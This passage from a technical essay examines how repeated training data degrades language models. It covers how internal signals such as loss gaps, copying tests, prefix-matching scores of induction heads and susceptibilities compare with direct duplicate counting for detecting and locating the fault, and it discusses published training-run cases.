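A corpus of 10 million documents that express 5 million meanings is effectively smaller for a stronger model. A weak model with $\rho = 0.1$ gets the benefit of about 8.3 million independent documents, while a strong one with $\rho = 0.8$ gets the benefit of only about 3.8 million. Large corpora also contain more close matches than would be expected from smaller samples. Among 192 million documents from an already deduplicated corpus, the similarity between nearest neighbours rose much faster than expected once samples grew beyond about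 10 million documents. In a fully synthetic corpus, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

The evidence that semantic duplicates make larger models worse is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so they used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. They drew training text at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents and found that small pools hurt models with 344 million parameters more than models with 34 million. But each model's token budget was proportional to its size, so the larger models drew about ten times as many tokens from the same pool and saw each document about ten times as often. Those extra repeats could explain the greater harm even if larger models are no more sensitive to each repeat.

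These runs also spread the repeats across the whole pool, which makes them more like training for several epochs than like the 2022 mixture. Translations and paraphrases might never do the kind of damage that a small repeated subset does, because a model can't predict a paraphrase word for word from its memory of the original. They could waste training compute and still leave the copying circuit intact. Testing this would require comparing a mixture that has many paraphrases of a few documents with one that has the same number of exact copies.

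## Can internal measurements reveal a fault in the training data?

Deduplication misses some repeated text, and more repetition can enter later, when developers give a source extra weight or the software that feeds text to the model loses its place. Hernandez and colleagues describe their results as "a tool for predicting and diagnosing data-repetition-related problems". Diagnosis involves noticing that something is wrong, identifying repetition as the cause, and finding the repeated text. Tests of copying and of induction heads can help with the first task, but the other two mostly require the training data.

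### Loss on the suspected text

Hernandez and colleagues recommend watching for training loss on the repeated subset to approach zero, a warning sign that does not involve induction heads. It works well when a developer already suspects a particular subset, such as a copy of Wikipedia that the model sees many times. The developer also needs to measure loss on unseen text from the same source, because some sources are easy to predict even without repetition.

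If no particular data is suspected, one can start with the gap between training loss and loss on unseen text. The two should be almost equal if the model sees nearly all its text once and both sets come from the same sources. In the earlier example of a model that memorizes 10% of its training tokens and has a loss of 2.2 nats on everything else, the gap is 0.22 nats. At a repeated fraction of 3%, the gap is about 0.07 nats, still larger than the rise of about 0.04 nats in general loss.

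Comparing a model's performance on duplicated training text and on unseen text requires unseen text without the duplicates. Lee and colleagues found that a sentence about wedding design that is heavily duplicated in C4 also occurs 61 times in the validation set. If developers split off a validation set at random before removing duplicates, the model will also do well on the copies there, and the gap in performance will mostly disappear.

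To find the repeated text, a developer can score training documents one at a time. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar procedure, which runs the final model on its training batches again to measure how well it has retained each one. The paper uses these scores to decide when in training to show the best data, but they could also expose memorized documents. Retention depends on when the model saw a batch, so a fair comparison uses other text from the same stage of training.

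A small random sample of training documents is enough to find suspected repeats. In a run with a 10% repeated fraction, about 100 of every 1,000 sampled documents come from the repeated subset, and each would have a suspiciously low loss. Licences, tables and other formulaic text can also have a low loss, so the last step is to search the training data for more copies of the suspicious documents.

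### Counting the duplicates directly

Anyone with the training data can count exact copies without a model. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) did this by computing a hash (a short code derived from the text) for each document and counting the matches. In the Pile, 139 million documents belonged to 64.6 million clusters of identical texts, an average of about 2.2 documents per cluster.

An average like this could hide a small group of documents with hundreds of copies each. For a similar reason, Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that reporting the share of a corpus that is duplicated is not enough. A useful measurement gives the number of tokens at each repeat count.

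A check for repeated data should cover the text the model received during training as well as the stored corpus. Sampling weights and extra epochs change how often text repeats, and a faulty data loader can repeat text even if the corpus contains no duplicates. A log of document identifiers in training order would reveal both.

Counting duplicates works poorly on small samples because the sample must include at least two copies of a document, whereas loss can flag a memorized document from a single copy. If documents in the 2022 study's 100-million-token subset averaged 1,000 tokens, the subset would contain 100,000 distinct documents. A sample of 1,000 training documents would then include about 100 from the subset, with only about a 5% chance that any two were copies of each other.

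### What each signal can do

An outside researcher can use the copying test and the prefix-matching score on a model without access to its training data. The copying test needs only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. The prefix-matching score also needs the model's attention patterns.

Both measurements need an undamaged model for comparison. Calculating an effective model size requires control models of many sizes, but a developer who only wants to detect a problem could use one undamaged model of the same size with a similar training setup. Random tokens or invented names would make a better copying test than *Harry Potter*, which a model may have memorized.

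| Signal | What it needs | Noticing a fault | Identifying repetition | Finding the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on suspected text | Training text, comparable unseen text and the model | Yes, once the model has memorized the text | Usually | Yes, if scored by document |
| Copying test | The model and a control | Yes | No | No |
| Prefix-matching score | Attention patterns and a control, plus early checkpoints to study timing | Sometimes | No | No |
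| Duplicate count | Training data, ideally as the model received it | No, it shows a risk but not damage | Shows that repetition exists, not that it did harm | Yes, except for paraphrases |

Poor copying is probably the most sensitive sign of damage when only a small fraction of the training data is repeated. In the 2022 study, copying worsened far more than general loss did at those fractions. But many other faults could also make a model copy badly.

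### An engineer sees a low prefix-matching score

Suppose an engineer is training a 1-billion-parameter model on batches of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. After 20 billion tokens, the best head has a prefix-matching score of 0.3. An earlier model of the same size reached 0.8.

The heads might not have formed yet. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which they begin to form:

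$$N_{\text{PT}} = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the context length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and the predictions correlated closely with what they observed ($r = 0.986$) in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For the engineer's run, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. The model is far past that point, so waiting is unlikely to help.

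Several other causes remain:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The model copies in a way the score doesn't measure | Test copying of random tokens, which should be normal |
| Large batches, which left weaker heads after a fixed number of tokens | Compare the two models after the same number of updates |
| Short contexts | Check document lengths and whether the model can attend across document boundaries |
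| Little in-context repetition | Measure how often token pairs recur and how reliably |
| A change in architecture | Train small models with the old and new designs on the same data |
| A repeated subset | Compare training loss with loss on unseen text, score individual documents and count duplicates |

A small model can help separate these causes. The engineer could train a 50-million-parameter model on a random 1-billion-token sample of the same data, with the same batch size and context length. If the repeated subset appears 100 times in the full 20 billion tokens, the sample would contain about five copies of each document, far too few to harm a model of that size. A low score in the small model would therefore suggest that the cause is the batches, the contexts or the text itself. If the small model has normal induction heads for its training length, a repeated subset becomes more likely,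 though a fault that affects only large models would produce the same result.

With these settings, the small model's training would end soon after its induction heads began to form, so the engineer should compare it with another small model trained on data known to be clean, not with the earlier large model.

Saved checkpoints would also help, because they show how the score changed during training. A score that never rose suggests short contexts or too little in-context repetition. A score that rose and then fell would fit later damage by memorization, although nobody seems to have recorded such a curve in a model trained on a repeated subset. The engineer has to plan for early checkpoints before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 over their first billion tokens, and they note that the first OLMo models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, have none before about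 4 billion tokens. The heads have probably formed by then.

If a repeated subset caused the problem, the loss on individual documents and the duplicate count will confirm it. The prefix-matching score shows only that something may be wrong, and a copying test could have revealed that too.

### When looking at the heads is worth the trouble

Measurements by Aoyama and colleagues suggest that induction heads could give an earlier warning than some measures of behaviour but not others. As the heads formed, the prefix-matching score rose slightly before accuracy on a copying task. But accuracy improves only when the right token becomes the model's first choice, and the right token's average rank improved at about the same time as the prefix-matching score. These results are about heads forming, and damage could follow a different order.

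The score is more useful for finding which part of the copying circuit has broken down, when used with a score for previous-token heads. Knowing which part has failed helps test the displacement hypothesis, but a developer who has found the duplicates will remove them whichever part it is.

In one case, the score could catch a change that a copying test misses. Sabry and Belz found signs of redundant heads, so a model might lose some of its induction heads and still copy well for a while. We don't know whether this happens when training data is repeated. Losing spare heads might also be harmless, which would make the warning a false alarm.

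Hernandez and colleagues asked whether some neurons indicate that a text is repeated, and whether researchers could use neurons to observe and edit the repeated sequences. Such neurons could show that repetition is the cause, which a prefix-matching score can't do. To find the repeated text, researchers would still need candidate documents to run through the model, or a way to make the model reproduce it.

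### Patterning: from the circuit back to the data

A method that links a circuit to the text that strengthens or weakens it might help locate a fault in the training data as well as detect it. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) develops such a method and tests it on induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads.

The method relies on susceptibilities, which estimate how one part of a model would respond if one piece of training text counted slightly more. For an attention head, the idea is roughly this:

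1. Start from the trained model and vary the head's parameters at random, staying close to their trained values and favouring settings with low loss.
2. For each variation, record the change in loss on the training text as a whole and on one particular token in its context.
3. Calculate how strongly the two changes go together.

In symbols, the susceptibility of head $C$ to token $y$ after context $x$ is

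$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy}-L\right],$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss from varying only that head, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token and $L$ is the overall loss. Subtracting $L$ removes the effect of variations that make every token harder to predict.

Doing this for all 16 heads and many tokens gives a large table. Principal component analysis of the table finds groups of heads that respond to the same kinds of token. In the original model, the first component accounted for 96% of the variation and the second for 2%. The second component is the useful one because it separates word endings from tokens that complete a repeated pair, and the rest of the model from the induction circuit. In a biology abstract, for example, rare terms stood out on this component only from their second appearance onward.

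If $\chi$ is the table, a small change $dh$ in the weights of the training tokens changes the model's structure by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. To get a desired change, Wang and Murfet solve this equation backwards:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest suitable change in the weights. For induction heads, this amounts to changing the weights of tokens according to their score on the second component.

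The model was retrained with the strongest induction tokens weighted by 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss, using four random seeds for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. In the runs compared, the normal weight still gave the lowest loss on ordinary text, despite the stronger induction at higher weights.

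The result shows that susceptibilities can pick out text that matters to a known circuit, but they may not be necessary for this one. Şahin and colleagues' HAPAX also suppressed induction heads by ignoring tokens that complete a repeated pair, and a simple search can find those tokens with very little computation. Wang and Murfet's experiment did not include a version weighted by such a rule.

### What Patterning would need to trace duplicates

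Wang and Murfet did not look for duplicates, and their measure does not count them. It scores a token in its context, so identical copies of a document get the same scores. To estimate the combined effect of 100 copies, one would already have to know the repeat count and multiply one copy's score by it.

The tokens that become harmful when repeated may also not look like induction tokens, because a name the model has memorized no longer does much to strengthen the induction heads. One would need to know whether memorized text leaves a recognizable pattern in the susceptibilities and whether that pattern is connected to how the heads weaken.

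The equation also assumes tiny changes in the data, and a hundred copies is not tiny. In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet trained models to classify strings of parentheses, which the models could do either by checking the nesting or by counting each kind. They added examples meant to make the counting solution more complex. By their measure, both solutions instead became simpler, especially the nesting solution. More models learned to check the nesting, as intended, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for the approximation.

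Measuring susceptibilities takes a lot of computation, whereas counting duplicates requires no training. Computing enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. They covered only about 4,000 training steps' worth of text, which the new models trained on several times. Measuring a single checkpoint on a smaller sample took about three times as much computation as training. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models and suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities.

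In a fairly small first test, researchers could train the same 3-million-parameter model with and without a known subset of documents repeated a harmful number of times. They could then compare susceptibilities for the repeated documents with those for similar documents the model saw once. If the two groups looked the same, the method would be of little use for tracing duplicates. If they differed, researchers could next test whether the method can find a repeated subset that they had not been told about.

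### What revealed repetition in real training runs

The best-documented case involves repetition within documents. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's investigation of unstable training in an earlier OLMo model. The model's loss sometimes spiked. Its gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss on a batch changes with the parameters, spiked more often, and large spikes in it often came before spikes in the loss.

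The team inspected the batches where spikes occurred and found many long runs of repeated n-grams (spans of 1 to 13 tokens). They removed documents with 32 or more such repeats in a sequence and excluded any that remained from the loss. In a comparison of two runs, excluding these sequences from the loss eliminated many, but not all, of the gradient spikes, and the gradient norm still grew slowly over the run.

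The link between particular sequences and spikes was inconsistent. A sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. Similar sequences also appeared in batches without spikes.

An internal measurement gave the first sign of the fault here, if the gradient norm counts as one. But it only showed which batch to inspect, and the team identified the repetition by reading the text. The repetition was also within a context, so this case doesn't show that a gradient norm would reveal documents repeated across a corpus. Hernandez and colleagues had speculated that repeated data might cause loss spikes if a model could memorize an easy batch in a single step. The OLMo result doesn't test this, since a model can predict a long run of repeated n-grams from the context without memorizing it.

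Spikes also have other causes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that the developers of Google's PaLM model trained on the batches around a spike again, starting from different checkpoints, and the spike did not recur, so the text alone could not explain it. The paper distinguishes the immediate trigger of a spike from the underlying instability that lets the trigger do damage.

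A more recent case is closer to cross-document repetition. *No Second Run* (2026) reports on the training of a 30-billion-parameter model by SII and Xinxu AI. During two pilot runs, AI agents watched the model's answers to greetings and simple questions and found three odd habits:

- Given the prompt "deepseek", the model produced something like a secret access key, then repeated a block of configuration text until it reached the length limit.
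- Asked for a dinner recommendation, it switched to a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense.
- Given a marker for a new example, it wrote an endless series of nearly identical division problems.

The agents wrote detectors for these patterns, ran them on all 1,053 subsets of the training data and traced the matches back through the processing stages. The causes were badly cleaned configuration files, a question-and-answer collection with too many examples of one template, and synthetic data written from prompts with too little variety. The second and third are template repetition, which a search for exact copies could easily miss. The team fixed the processing and re-evaluated the model. In each case, the problem showed up in the model's outputs, and a search of the data found the source.

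Internal metrics did give the first sign of a different kind of fault in the same project. The model sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and the agents noticed that two layers were distributing tokens very unevenly while the average over all layers looked normal. They traced this to the training code and optimizer settings, not the data. This is a good reason to measure individual parts of a model, but not to use those measurements to diagnose repetition.

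The team also found that its data loader failed to preserve the order of the text when a run resumed on a different arrangement of processors. The paper does not report that this repeated any text, but such a fault could cause repetition that counting duplicates in the stored corpus would not detect.

Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes another ordering fault. Near the end of training an open 32-billion-parameter model, the training loss shifted suddenly. The developers traced the shift to a poor method of shuffling the data and fixed it with a better one. They also found that a stored mathematics collection was contaminated. The Marin team's retrospective identifies the contamination as material from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Neither account treats these problems as repetition faults, but the shuffling fault shows how an ordinary loss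 curve can expose a problem in how the data is delivered.

No published case up to December 2026 seems to describe a prefix-matching score, or any other circuit measurement, revealing repeated training data before another signal did. This is weak evidence that such measurements could not have done so. Developers publish few accounts of their data faults. Also, the internal metrics that *No Second Run* lists are per-layer losses, gradient norms and the balance between experts, which developers can record without knowing what any attention head does.
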